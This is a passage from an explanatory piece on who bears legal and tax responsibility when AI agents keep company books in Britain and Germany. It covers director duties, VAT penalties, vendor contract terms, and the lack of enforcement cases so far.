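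British directors may approve accounts only if they are satisfied that these give a true and fair view. A director who approves accounts that break the rules commits an offence if they know this or are reckless about whether it is so. Trusting an agent that has passed sensible tests is unlikely to count as reckless, but ignoring months of warnings about its accruals might. In Germany, the managing directors of a limited company have a legal duty to ensure proper bookkeeping, and they remain responsible for it when they hand the work to an accountant or an AI agent.

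Responsibility for tax returns works in much the same way. Suppose an agent reclaims £2,400 of VAT twice on a British company's return. The company has to repay the extra £2,400 with interest. The tax authority can also charge a penalty of up to 30% of that amount, or £720, if the company was careless, but not if it took reasonable care. Records of who reviewed the return, and of how the company tested the agent, could therefore help it avoid the penalty.

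Like Wiles, COSO recommends a named owner for every AI tool, and adds that the owner needs the authority to change the tool. Appointing an owner doesn't release the directors from their duties.

Vendor contracts usually leave most of the risk with the customer. They commonly require the customer to check the results, exclude accounting and tax advice, and cap damages, as they do for wrong payments. Guarantees can cover less than they seem to. Intuit, for example, promises to pay penalties and interest caused by a calculation error in TurboTax. A similar promise for a bookkeeping agent would cover few of its errors, because these agents seldom miscalculate.

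A finance team may not be able to negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability, but it has a better chance of getting terms that help it find and explain errors. These include notice before the vendor changes the model, a full export of the logs, access for auditors and time to copy the records when the contract ends. Without an export, a German company that changes vendors in 2028 could lose the records behind entries it must be able to explain until 2034.

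No public enforcement case seems to have been brought over false accounts that an AI agent prepared, and no listed company seems to have blamed an agent for a material weakness. The best-known AI cases concern false claims about the technology. In April 2025, for example, US authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed its customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed most of them by hand.

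The lack of cases is weak evidence that agents keep accurate books. Accounting investigations often take years, and most companies began using agents only recently. Private companies seldom have to disclose weak controls, and a public company might describe such a problem as "insufficient review of journal entries" without mentioning that an agent wrote them.
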